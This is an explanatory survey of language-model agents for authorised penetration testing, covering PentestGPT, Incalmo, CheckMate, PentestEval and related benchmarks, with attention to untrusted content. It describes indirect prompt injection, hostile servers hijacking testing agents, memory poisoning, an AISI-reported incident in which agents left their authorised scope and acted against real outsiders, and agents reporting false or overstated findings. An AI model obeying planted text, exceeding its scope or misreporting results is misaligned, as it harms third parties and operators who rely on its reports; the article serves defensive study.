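# Autonomous language-model agents for penetration testing, and how they handle untrusted content

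## What a penetration test is and how a language model carries one out

Penetration testing is the authorised attack of a computer system to find and report its weaknesses. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines it as trying to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". A vulnerability assessment only looks for potential weaknesses. UK government guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, requires public services to do both, because a penetration test also shows how easily an intruder could use a weakness.

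Penetration testing goes back to the 1960s, when government and industry formed "tiger teams" to probe their own machines. It is still slow and expensive. *The Rise and Rise of LLM-powered PenTesting Systems* (Al-Sinani and Mitchell) cites estimates of around 80 hours of work for a single test, and a lasting shortage of people able to do it. Earlier attempts at automation helped mostly with the opening steps. Planning programs needed detailed knowledge of the target beforehand, and their fixed plans worked poorly when something unexpected happened. Language models can read the untidy output of security tools and use it to choose the next step, and research has grown accordingly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collected 81 papers, of which 2 date from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

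Most of the newer systems are agents, which are language models that choose actions, run tools and read the results in a loop. An agent has to read whatever its target sends back, and people other than the agent's operator wrote much of that material or could have altered it. Such material is untrusted content, and it is the source of most problems specific to these agents.

### Permission and scope

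Without permission, a penetration test would be a crime. The document that gives this permission is called the rules of engagement. NIST, the US standards institute, defines these in its glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* as guidelines and constraints that the parties set before a test starts, and which give the team authority for defined activities without further permission. Some tests are kept secret from the organisation's own technical staff so that managers can see how the staff react. Radack (2008) explains in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* that even then, upper management knows of the test and has approved it. If a test includes a supplier's software, the UK guidance requires the supplier's explicit consent as well as the owner's. It also advises a contract under which outside testers stop at once if they disrupt the service.

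The scope is the written list of systems that testers may touch and actions they may take. *How to do penetration tests*, a standard from a UK ministry, says the scope should list the network addresses, web addresses and code repositories under test, along with the attacks that testers must leave out, such as denial of service, which overloads a system until it stops responding. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a real test with a similar scope, which covered 12 sections of a university's computer science networks and about 8,000 machines. It excluded everything else, including other parts of the university's infrastructure, outside vendors and cloud providers. Even on the listed machines, the researchers ruled out any action that could lock accounts, destroy data or cause an outage, and any attempt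 to trick people into helping.

A command that is lawful against one machine may be an offence against its neighbour, and the two commands may differ by one digit in an address. Dev and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, call this the "policy proximity" problem and argue that it badly weakens defences that act on a model's inputs and outputs at run time. A filter for a customer-service chatbot can treat any request for an attack as suspicious, but a testing agent makes such requests routinely, and only the list of authorised targets determines which are permitted.

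### The stages of a test

NIST's guide divides a penetration test into four phases, and the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, written by practitioners, divides it into seven, but the order of work is nearly the same in both.

A penetration test begins with planning, when the client and testers agree on the aims, scope and rules. During reconnaissance, the testers gather information about the target, much of it from public sources such as domain registration records. In scanning and enumeration, they find out which machines respond and which services and versions those machines run. They compare these findings with known weaknesses, a step some standards list separately as vulnerability analysis. In exploitation, they try the promising weaknesses to see whether any of them lets an intruder in.

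Once inside, testers usually try to gain higher privileges and to reach other machines from the first one (lateral movement). This stage, called post-exploitation, helps the owner estimate how much damage a real intruder could do. Finally, the testers restore the system and write the report the owner is paying for, which covers how severe each weakness is, how easily an attacker could exploit it, and what to do about it. If they describe a weakness wrongly or assign it to the wrong machine, the finding may be worse for the owner than no finding, because staff will spend days looking for the weakness.

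### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into a penetration tester by wrapping it in software called a scaffold, which gives it tools, memory and often a plan. The three additions that He and colleagues single out are the ability to call tools, feedback from the environment, and memory that persists from step to step.

The operator first gives the model a goal, a scope and a description of the available tools. The model writes out an action, such as a request to run a network scanner against one address. The scaffold runs the scanner and adds the output to the text the model has received so far. The model reads this text and writes the next action. The loop repeats until the model marks the job as finished or uses up its budget. Dev and Nath describe the cycle as observe, plan, act.

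A language-model agent can carry out a penetration test without human involvement. PentestGPT, an early and influential system, relied on a human operator to run the commands and relay the results, but later designs such as Incalmo run on their own and divide the work among several components. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) covers 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents of all kinds, not just those for penetration testing. It found that 95% of the systems support fully autonomous operation and only 13% include any human review. These are research systems, and companies that sell penetration testing may well add more supervision, but the figures show that researchers have focused on autonomy.

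Every command adds to the text the model has to read, so a long test can produce more than the model can take in at once. Some scaffolds therefore summarise the earlier steps, clear the text and continue from the summary. A mistake in the summary then stays there, because the raw output that could have corrected it is gone.

As a hypothetical example of this loop, a small company orders a test of its public website, with one server in scope. The agent scans the server and sees in the output that one web service is running. It requests the front page, which looks ordinary, and then a folder mentioned there. The server returns a list of the folder's files, including one whose name suggests an old backup. The agent can't yet tell whether this is a weakness, because the list might be public on purpose or the file might require a password. It requests the file's first lines without logging in,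 receives them, and stops, because it has its proof and no reason to copy the company's data. The agent then reports the folder's address, the time of the request, evidence that no login was needed, and a severity rating, and recommends turning off the listing and moving the backup somewhere private.

### Why the agent must read untrusted content

The agent based every decision in that example on text from the server. It learned of the service from the scan, of the folder from the front page, and of the weakness when the server returned the file. An office assistant can ignore messages from strangers and still do useful work, but a testing agent can't ignore the server's replies, because its job is to examine that server.

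People other than a system's owner can also write to it. Customers fill in forms and post comments, and suppliers contribute code. An intruder may already be inside, which a test might uncover. Any of these people could leave text where an agent will find it.

This makes possible an attack called indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that an agent will read, to make it act against its operator's wishes. The attacker needs no access to the agent. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-completion tools and applications they had built for the purpose. Until then, most people had assumed that attempts to subvert a model would come from its user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves outside material, the line between data and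 instructions blurs, and processing a web page becomes something like running a stranger's program.

Comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack, helps explain why prompt injection is hard to fix. In SQL injection, text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a query is the command, so that the database never executes the rest. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the NCSC in December 2025, argues that language models offer no equivalent. A model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's web page as one sequence of text, and it uses all of that text in the same way, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). He concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should plan for a component that is "inherently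 confusable".

Developers label each stretch of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and they train models to give these sources different authority. The model should treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise each label from the model's internal activity. Since the wording never varied, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation about gardening. With correct labels, they gave passages of model reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with every label removed and 85% with the whole conversation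 labelled as the user's. The results depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on its label.

This is good evidence about mechanism and some evidence about behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Models do not obey everything they read, however. In one of the agent tests, standard planted commands worked in 0–2% of attempts against all but one of the models, and in 26% against the exception. Ye and colleagues suspect that the resistant models have memorised what familiar attacks look like and would do worse against unfamiliar ones. They cite work in which human attackers succeeded nearly every time against models with almost perfect scores on standard tests. A model's low failure rate on known attacks therefore gives an operator limited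 reassurance, because the next attacker can choose different wording.

David C passes on a simple rule for limiting the damage: while a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. The rule suits a program that sorts email, but a testing agent that followed it strictly would lose its tools at the target's first reply and couldn't continue the test. Designers of testing agents therefore have to look for a more selective way to limit the damage.

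### Three boundaries and three levels of access

Dev and Nath offer a threat model, which describes who might attack a system and by what route. In their model, the system under attack is the testing agent. The model excludes weaknesses in the target, since the purpose of the test is to find them. It has three boundaries, where trusted parts of the system meet less trusted ones.

The model boundary lies between the underlying language model and the agent that developers build on it. An attacker who poisons the training data crosses it long before any test begins. The context boundary lies between the operator's instructions and everything else the model reads while it works, including the target's replies, retrieved documents and stored memory. The execution boundary lies between the model's text and the actions it leads to, so a misled model has produced only text until one of its commands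 is run.

Dev and Nath then sort adversaries by what they are able to change. Set beside the boundaries, their three levels come out as follows.

| Level of access | What the adversary can change | Boundary mainly at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training text, fine-tuning data, human preference data, model updates | Model |
| Run-time context | Prompts, replies and service messages from the target, retrieved documents, stored memory | Context |
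| Agent architecture | Tool definitions, plug-ins, tool outputs, messages between agents | Execution |

Dev and Nath place prompt injection at the model boundary when they introduce their diagram, but at the context boundary when they discuss it in detail. The later placement agrees better with their own definitions. A successful injection also tends to cross two boundaries. It enters as text through the context boundary and does its harm as a command through the execution boundary, so a designer can try to stop it at either one.

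They consider the adversary with access to the run-time context the most realistic one for agents in actual use, because this access is the easiest to get. To poison a model, an attacker must get into its supply chain, and to tamper with an agent's architecture, an attacker must get into its tools or messages. To influence what the agent reads, an attacker only has to write something on the target, since the operator then sends the agent to read it. The argument seems right about opportunity, but it doesn't address motive, and a client who has paid for a test has little reason to sabotage it. Planted text is more likely to come from third parties with something to hide or gain, and from defenders whose systems an agent is attacking without permission.

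### Misreading, manipulation and leaving the scope

Every threat model assumes an adversary, but a testing agent can go wrong without one. The public cases involve three different failures, which are easy to confuse because they may produce the same visible result.

An agent can misread content even when nobody is trying to deceive it. In the university test, Lin and colleagues saw their agent report that it had logged in with a default password, because the server's replies carried the web's standard code for success. The server had in fact rejected the password and sent the agent back to the login page, and the code meant only that this page had been delivered. A person using a browser would have seen the login form again. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) breaks down such errors by cause, for models attacking a practice network built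 around Microsoft's directory of accounts and permissions. Without a system of checks, the models produced 7 to 9 false positives (reported weaknesses that do not exist or do not work as described) in each run. Of these, 34% came from taking an error message as a sign of success, 28% from assuming that a password or other credential was valid because it had the right format, and 38% from output that the model had made up. With automatic checks and votes among several models, between 90% and 97% of reported findings were genuine.

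The same weakness also affects reporting. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of people who test with the help of language models, found that some draft reports overstated what an attack had achieved, assigned results to the wrong machine or left out earlier findings. Several of these errors were found because a participant asked the model to check its work, and an agent that runs alone has nobody to prompt that check.

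Manipulation by planted content differs because somebody intends the error. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, showed that a hostile web server could use its replies to take over a testing agent and potentially give the attacker access to the system the agent runs on. Checking findings more carefully does little against this, because the harm may come from a command the agent runs during the test rather than from anything in its report. Lin and colleagues state that none of their agents deviated because of adversarial content, but they don't describe planting any, so their result doesn't show how the agents would have responded to it.

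An agent can also leave its scope when nobody has misled it. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a security exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete the exercise and kept looking for other ways to do so when the intended route was hard. In some runs the prompt wrongly implied that no solution existed within the scope, but agents also left the scope in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone, which a human professional would have taken as understood.

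Independent verification catches an agent's misreadings, and limiting what the agent may do after reading untrusted text reduces the harm from manipulation. Network controls that enforce the test's scope work regardless of why the agent tries to leave it, which matters because the reason may be hard to establish afterwards. An agent that attacks a machine outside the scope may have confused two addresses in a scan, followed a planted instruction, or picked that machine as the quickest way to its goal. Telling these causes apart requires a full record of what the agent read and wrote.

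## PentestGPT and Incalmo: how the agents are built

How far a model gets in a penetration test depends partly on the software around it. PentestGPT, from 2023, organised the work so that the model would not lose track of it. Incalmo, from 2025, handled most of the detailed work and left the model to set the goals.

### PentestGPT

Before designing PentestGPT, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested three ordinary chatbots, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, on breaking into 13 practice machines. They divided the work into 182 smaller tasks. A professional tester ran each command exactly as the model wrote it, even when it was plainly wrong, and reported the result back to the model. GPT-4 completed 5 of the machines and 95 of the smaller tasks. Bard completed 2 machines and GPT-3.5 completed 1.

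The models could choose a scanner, read its output and suggest what to try next, but they struggled to keep track of a longer test. The most common cause of failure, in 74 of 195 trials, was that results the model still needed had dropped out of its context window. The models also favoured recent text, so they kept working on one service and neglected others they had found earlier. Deng and colleagues doubted that a larger context window would solve this, because one tool can produce thousands of tokens of output and the preference for recent text would remain.

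PentestGPT is modelled on a human team in which a lead tester keeps track of the whole test and junior testers do single jobs without knowing the rest. It has three modules, each with its own language-model conversation.

The reasoning module does the lead tester's job. It keeps a task tree, an outline of the test in ordinary language that divides tasks into subtasks and gives each a status such as completed, failed or to do. When a result comes in, the module updates the tree and checks that only the lowest-level tasks have changed, since the whole plan should never be rewritten because of one result. If anything else has changed, the model has to correct its update. The module then lists the open tasks, estimates which is most likely to lead to success, and passes that one on.

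The generation module turns the chosen task into exact commands. It starts a new conversation for every task so that earlier tasks can't distract the model. The parsing module shortens long material before it reaches the reasoning module. The human operator runs the commands, labels each piece of output by type, and can question the plan or correct the tree.

Untrusted content enters mainly through the parsing module, which reads tool output, web pages and source code from the target. The reasoning module reads summaries of that material and uses them to write a task description for the generation module. Deng and colleagues included a human operator to supply expertise and correct the model. The operator also saw the target's replies in full and handled every command before it ran.

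With GPT-4, PentestGPT completed 6 of the 7 easy machines and 2 of the 4 medium ones, while GPT-4 alone completed 4 and 1. Neither completed a hard machine. Deng and colleagues then switched off one module at a time. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning module, which keeps an explicit plan. Without it, PentestGPT completed only 53.6% as many small tasks as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 alone. Without the generation module, it did slightly better than GPT-4 alone, and removing the parsing module made little difference.

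They also tried PentestGPT on ten machines then in use on Hack The Box, a training site. It completed five according to their results, but four according to their introduction. A machine counted as completed if at least one of five attempts succeeded. Overall, 17 of the 50 attempts succeeded.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the operator. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) cites a demonstration in which the operator worked out without PentestGPT's help that a firewall was making a tool fail. According to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026), the current version directs the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex and no longer has a human in the loop.

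### Incalmo

An intruder in a company's network often has to pass through several machines to reach anything valuable. For *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and first tested existing systems on ten of them. PentestGPT quit after at most six commands. The best performer was a simple system in which a model wrote commands directly, following a prompt the researchers had prepared with an expert.

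Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of even this system's tasks were irrelevant to the goal, and it carried out between 6% and 41% incorrectly. It also overloaded the model with text. In one run of 108 commands, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

Singer and colleagues concluded that the model was working at too low a level. Expert attackers think in terms of goals, such as getting from one machine to another, and use reliable tools for the details. In Incalmo, a language model acts as planner and can choose from five kinds of goal: scan a network, look for information on a machine, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, and copy data out. It writes its plan as a short Python program, which can also query Incalmo's records, for instance to list every known machine on a public network and request a scan of each. The planner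 reads the resulting output and error messages, which may contain names and text that someone on the target chose.

Components called task agents carry out the goals. In the standard version, these are conventional programs with no language model. They translate each goal into commands and draw on a library of known techniques, so the planner never has to get a command's syntax right. The task agents receive scan output and the files found on the target in raw form.

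Three services support the planner and the task agents:

- The environment state service is a database of what the agents have discovered, such as machines and the services they run. Its untrusted content consists of facts that conventional programs extract from command output.
- The attack graph service works out which machines might be reachable next, and by what route. It takes its facts from the database, including any false ones.
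- The command-and-control service keeps a connection to every machine already under Incalmo's control and sends commands to it. It receives whatever those machines send back.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, Incalmo reached at least one valuable machine or file in 37 of the 40 networks. The strongest earlier system, using the same model, did so in 3. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a review of 111 studies and cites this result as an exception to a generally poor record on multi-stage attacks. Incalmo's successful runs took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

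The measure is generous, because collecting one valuable item in one of five attempts was enough to count as a success. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts in 28 networks and collected every valuable item in 9 networks. The other system collected at most 24% of the valuable items in any network.

Incalmo had a library of working techniques, while its rival had to write its own commands, but the library evidently wasn't sufficient for Incalmo's success. When Singer and colleagues replaced the planner's five high-level goals with 19 smaller ready-made actions that mirrored the same library, all ten models they tried failed on all ten test networks. Much of the benefit came from letting the model plan in large steps.

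The other parts mattered less. When the planner could not query the database or the attack graph, Incalmo succeeded in 1 to 5 fewer of the ten networks, depending on the model. The choice of model also made a modest difference, as the full system succeeded in 6 to 9 of the ten networks with every model, including small ones.

Singer and colleagues also replaced the conventional task agents with language models. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 handled the planning and all five jobs, Incalmo failed in all three test networks. When it replaced only the agent that moves between machines, Incalmo succeeded in all three. The researchers allowed these agents ten exchanges per task, and current models would probably do better, so this is weak evidence that the work needs conventional programs.

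In the three networks where the full system failed, the planner had to scan once from outside and again from inside, and it did not account for the two scans giving different results. In other runs it stopped after the first valuable item, although it could have found further routes in the attack graph. The simulated networks had only known weaknesses and no defenders. Incalmo later failed when Lin and colleagues tested it on a live university network.

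### Who makes the plan, and what shape it has

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers a scheme for comparing such designs by three components. A planner selects the next step, an executor turns that step into commands and runs them, and a perceptor converts the output into a form the planner can use. The table applies the scheme to five systems from the paper's review and, in the last row, to Incalmo.

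| System | Planner | Executor | Perceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT (2023) | Model with a task tree | Model writes commands, human runs them | Model |
| AutoPT | Model with a fixed set of stages | Model | Model |
| VulnBot | Model with a task graph | Model, aided by records of past tasks | Model |
| ChainReactor | Classical planner | Ready-made actions, human runs them | Rules and a model |
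| CheckMate | Classical planner that a model keeps up to date | Model and ready-made actions | Model |
| Incalmo | Model with five kinds of goal | Conventional programs | Conventional programs |

The perceptor reads everything the target sends back and passes its version to the planner. An executor built on a model also reads raw output while correcting its own commands, and in some systems it reads articles or code published by strangers.

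Classical planning describes the state of the world as a list of facts, and gives each action the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. The planner is guaranteed to find a sequence of actions that leads to the goal if one exists. But this method assumes complete information and predictable actions, and penetration testing has neither. A language model can work with partial information, but on a long plan it loses track of what it has done, repeats steps and makes up outcomes.

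Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches in CheckMate. A classical planner works out which actions are possible and chooses one, a model carries it out, and a model rewrites the output as facts for the next round. On test cases from a public collection of deliberately vulnerable software, Claude Code with no special scaffold did better than every earlier system. CheckMate improved on Claude Code's success rate by more than 20% and cut the time and cost by more than half.

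The planner's guarantee holds only for the facts it has. If the perceptor records a decoy as a real weakness, the planner will make a logical plan to attack the decoy. Moving the planning out of the model makes the plan more consistent, but the agent must still read untrusted content correctly.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' plans into linear, tree and graph designs. A linear plan follows the stages of a test in order, which is simple but works badly when a late discovery calls for more reconnaissance. A tree such as PentestGPT's keeps several options open. Each entry has exactly one parent, though, so a step that needs a password from one branch and a machine from another doesn't fit neatly. A graph can link a step to everything it depends on, but the software then has more connections to keep correct.

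### One agent or several

Developers often divide the work among several agents with different roles. This shortens the text each agent processes, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source systems on one set of web exercises with the same underlying model. Three of the top six on easy and medium exercises were single agents. On hard exercises, the single agents used more text per call than most of the multi-agent systems, which could split the material between roles. In a multi-agent system, each agent also reads messages from the others, and these may repeat text from the target.

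Peng and colleagues also tested two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with only a short prompt. The agents scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the purpose-built systems. Extra components sometimes lowered scores. Six systems had a knowledge base, a store of reference material the agent can search, and removing it markedly improved three of them. One rose from 42 to 57 because its agent had been retrieving material that didn't fit the target and then pursuing weaknesses that weren't there. A knowledge base contains text and code written by outsiders, so it is a source of untrusted content even when the target is harmless.

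Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, asked which abilities a system of several modules lacks. They took PentestGPT and two similar designs, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, which they rebuilt from published descriptions. To each they added one function at a time:

- Shared memory preserves results from one stage to the next, including text from the target.
- Structured messages pass one module's results to another, along with any target text they contain.
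- Checks before each tool call prevent needless or repeated actions, and rely on the recorded results of earlier commands.
- Adaptive planning revises the plan after a failure, based on feedback that comes from the target.
- Real-time monitoring watches for changes on the network, which anyone connected to it might cause.

The table gives the percentage of small tasks that each agent completed.

| Function added | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
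|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 41.2 | 52.1 |
| Shared memory | 38.2 | 54.9 | 56.3 |
| Structured messages | 41.5 | 57.4 | 63.9 |
| Checks before tool calls | 40.0 | 54.1 | 58.7 |
| Adaptive planning | 53.0 | 52.2 | 72.4 |
| Real-time monitoring | 30.9 | 46.2 | 57.1 |

Adaptive planning helped AutoAttacker and PenHeal most, and structured messages helped PentestGPT most. Real-time monitoring added 5 points to each. Without it, every agent failed all the tasks that involve intercepting live traffic, where timing matters.

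The exact sizes of these gains may not be reliable, because for each of the three agents, the starting score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce that total three times, especially since the functions fix some of the same problems. The table is better evidence that all five functions help than of how much each one contributes.

In the same study, GPT-4 working as a single agent completed 72.7% of the small tasks, far more than unmodified PentestGPT. Deng and colleagues had found the reverse in 2023, on different tasks. Splitting the work evidently helps only if the parts share information, which fits the gains from shared memory and messages.

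### Failures that better tools cure

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) is a follow-up by several of PentestGPT's designers. They ran five systems and read the records of 200 failed attempts, 40 from each. In 42% of them, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool, used one incorrectly or misread its output. The other 58% were planning failures. The agent had shown that it could use its tools, but it forgot a finding, committed too early to one approach, kept gathering information without acting on it, or failed to connect one stage to the next.

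To check this division, the researchers gave the original PentestGPT better instructions for its tools. Its success rate on 104 web exercises rose from 27% to 38%. Most of these exercises take one to three steps, and better tools fixed 68% of the failures on them. On a practice network of five Windows machines, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted regardless of the tools.

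Newer models are also making some of the older designs redundant. The five systems solved between 27% and 39% of the web exercises with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, a narrower range. Deng and colleagues argue that features such as PentestGPT's summaries made up for the short memory of 2023 models and become less useful as models improve. They think planning over many steps remains hard because the difficulty comes from the task itself.

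They trace the planning failures to one missing ability: the agents couldn't estimate how hard a line of attack would be, so they didn't know when to give up. Their new system, PentestGPT v2, calculates a difficulty score for each branch of its plan:

difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

*H* is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled from 0 to 1 against the other branches. *E* is the strength of the evidence, *C* is the share of the model's text limit already in use, and *S* is the success rate on this branch so far. The agent goes back to gathering information if the score is above 0.6 and goes ahead if it is below 0.3. In between, the model decides. The planner usually drops a branch that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts.

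Suppose a branch looks long (*H* = 0.8), has moderate evidence behind it (*E* = 0.5), has used 30% of the available text (*C* = 0.3) and has mostly failed (*S* = 0.2). Its score is 0.24 + 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.61, so the agent looks for more information before trying again.

PentestGPT v2 has two other main parts. A tool layer gives the model 38 security tools with fixed input and output formats, and reads the tools' raw output. A memory outside the conversation records machines, services, passwords and open sessions, which the software extracts from the target's replies. The planner receives the same material as evidence scores and results.

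Deng and colleagues added the parts to GPT-5.2 one at a time. The tool layer raised the success rate on the web exercises from 54% to 68%, but on the Windows network the agent still took over only 2 of the 5 machines. Adding the planner raised this to 3, and adding the memory raised it to 4. On the web exercises, the planner and memory together raised the success rate by another 17 percentage points. These results support their account of the two kinds of failure, though each gain on the Windows network was only one machine, and the team was testing its own system.

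The researchers acknowledge that the difficulty score can't distinguish a hard problem from a new one. On one machine with an undocumented protocol, the agent dropped the only branch that could have worked after three failed attempts. They also warn that a convincing decoy can put false information into the agent's records, because the agent can't tell a trap from a genuine weakness. The formula adds to this problem because evidence comes largely from the target's replies. A decoy that looks vulnerable raises *E*, which lowers the difficulty score and makes the agent more likely to pursue the decoy's branch.

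### Memory, and what gets lost between stages

PentestGPT's parsing module keeps the model's working text short by summarizing. Another method is to store everything and retrieve the passages that most resemble the current question. Deng and colleagues considered this for the first PentestGPT but found that many tool outputs look almost alike, which makes the search less accurate. Incalmo and PentestGPT v2 instead keep facts in a database and give the model only the ones it needs.

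PentestGPT v2 builds a new prompt for each step from the actions that led there, the facts about the current target and short summaries of the other branches. It starts compressing the less relevant parts when the prompt reaches 40% of the model's context limit. Deng and colleagues chose that threshold after a test showed that a model can lose track of facts that are still in its prompt. Accuracy fell from 94% to 78% at 60% of the limit, and to 61% at 80%.

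Peng and colleagues also found that memory was a key factor in performance, and that several multi-agent systems performed worse because they handled it poorly. In exercises that required combining several weaknesses, only about 17% of attempts completed the whole chain.

In the review of 111 studies, five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, read experiments from 2025 and 2026 and found the same problem across the field, Markovic reports. Agents often complete single stages but lose important information between them. An agent may lose track of which machine a password belongs to, whether a login session is still open, which route leads to another part of the network, or what it is allowed to access. The reviewers attribute most failed moves between machines to outdated information about the network. When agents mistake a failed action for a success, they also pass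 the error on to other tools and agents.

A database reduces forgetting, but it can also preserve mistakes. The first PentestGPT checked that an update had changed the right part of the tree, but not whether the new entry was true. The reviewers therefore want agents to record where each password came from before trying it. Memory that lasts beyond a single test adds another risk. One study in the review found that a hostile web page could plant instructions in a web agent's long-term memory, and that they persisted into later sessions on other sites.

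## Two academic benchmarks: PentestEval and the 300-server test

Many of the success rates in the previous section come from the systems' designers, who also chose the targets. A benchmark instead gives different models or systems the same tasks under the same rules. Two academic benchmarks produced very different headline figures. On PentestEval, the best systems without a human operator succeeded in 31% of runs. In a test on 300 servers, the best model broke into 69.3% of one group of targets.

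### PentestEval

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PentestEval*, divided a penetration test into six stages to find out where models go wrong. They built 12 vulnerable web systems based on real incidents of the past decade and drew 346 tasks from them. Each system takes two to five steps to break into. Three experienced testers attacked each system independently, and a panel of five then merged their solutions into a reference answer for every stage.

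In the first stage, information collection, standard tools rather than a language model scanned the target and recorded its open ports, software versions and pages in a profile. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, attempted the other five stages. For each stage, the researchers gave the model the experts' correct answer to the previous one, so an early mistake couldn't lower a later score. In the table below, an exploit is a script or command that takes advantage of a weakness.

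| Stage | The model's task | What the score measures | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness gathering | Find weaknesses that might affect the target | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Weakness filtering | Remove those that don't apply | Overlap with the experts' shorter list | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Attack decision-making | Rate which weakness to try next | Agreement with the experts' ratings | 0.25 | 0.34 |
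| Exploit generation | Write an exploit | Share that have the intended effect | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Exploit revision | Repair an exploit that doesn't run | Share that run after at most five attempts | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The overlap score is the number of weaknesses on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose the experts list 10 weaknesses and a model lists 12, of which 5 match. The two lists contain 17 different weaknesses, so the score is 5/17, or 0.29, the same as the models' average.

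For attack decision-making, the model and the experts each rate every weakness from 0 to 4. The score multiplies the correlation between the two rankings by the overlap between their top-rated weaknesses. In one case, Qwen-Plus's ranking correlated almost perfectly with the experts' (0.976), but it gave its top rating to only one of the three weaknesses the experts had put first, so it scored about a third of 0.976, or 0.325. The models' average of 0.25 is poor, because ranking the weaknesses by their standard severity ratings scored 0.245. The measure is strict, however, so this average doesn't mean that models choose badly three times out of four.

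Yang and colleagues traced many of the errors to specific causes. When gathering weaknesses, models found only 17% of those without an entry in the public catalogue, and they often investigated the web framework and overlooked the application running on it. About half of the filtering errors came from misreading version ranges written with mathematical symbols, although models interpreted the same ranges correctly when they were written in words. When choosing what to attack, models judged each weakness separately and missed that one attack had to come before another, such as gaining administrator access before using an administrator-only function. Their average score doubled to 0.50 when the researchers gave them the aim of each step.

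Most of the exploits (69%) ran without a syntax error, but far fewer worked. Nearly half of the failed exploits lacked required settings, and in about a third the model had "corrected" unusual characters that the attack depended on. Models refused in only 6 of 648 runs, so refusals had almost no effect. Claude 3.7 scored best at gathering and filtering weaknesses but tied for worst at writing exploits. That last score may be too low because the researchers limited its replies to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off longer scripts.

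### The 31% result and the autonomous agents

To test complete attacks, Yang and colleagues ran every language-model system three times on each of the 12 targets, using GPT-4o as the model. Each system started with the profile from the information-collection stage. A run succeeded if it reached the last step of the experts' attack, which usually meant running commands on the target.

| System | Successful runs out of 36 | Success rate |
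|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT with a human expert | 14 | 39% |
| PentestGPT, automated | 11 | 31% |
| Simple pipeline that follows the five stages | 11 | 31% |
| Nuclei, a conventional scanner | 4 | 11% |
| VulnBot | 2 | 6% |
| PentestAgent | 1 | 3% |

VulnBot and PentestAgent, both designed to be fully autonomous, did worse than a scanner with no language model. Autonomy alone can't explain this, because the pipeline and the automated PentestGPT also ran without a human. Yang and colleagues blame general prompts that leave the model to organise the work, so it jumps from a broad plan to an attack without properly examining what it has found.

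On one target, for example, an initial attack made the server reveal part of its source code, which mentioned a hidden page that could run commands. The pipeline added this page to its list of weaknesses straight away. PentestGPT tried it only after other attempts had failed, and PentestAgent, which followed a fixed routine based on known types of weakness, never used it.

Their near-total failure is weaker evidence about autonomous agents in general, because it involves two designs running on a 2024 model, and VulnBot's default settings allowed each of its three roles only five interactions. Two of PentestEval's authors also helped design PentestGPT, which did best.

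### The 300-server test

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested whether models could break into a server they had been told nothing about. They selected 30 publicly known weaknesses in open-source software from 2015 to 2025, each of which allowed an attacker to run commands on the machine remotely. For each weakness they built ten servers, five running the vulnerable service alongside one secure service and five running it alongside three. They chose the secure services at random from 14 common ones and used the latest stable versions.

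This produced 300 servers, but the ten that share a weakness are nearly the same target in different surroundings. The test therefore covers a narrower range of problems than 300 unrelated servers would.

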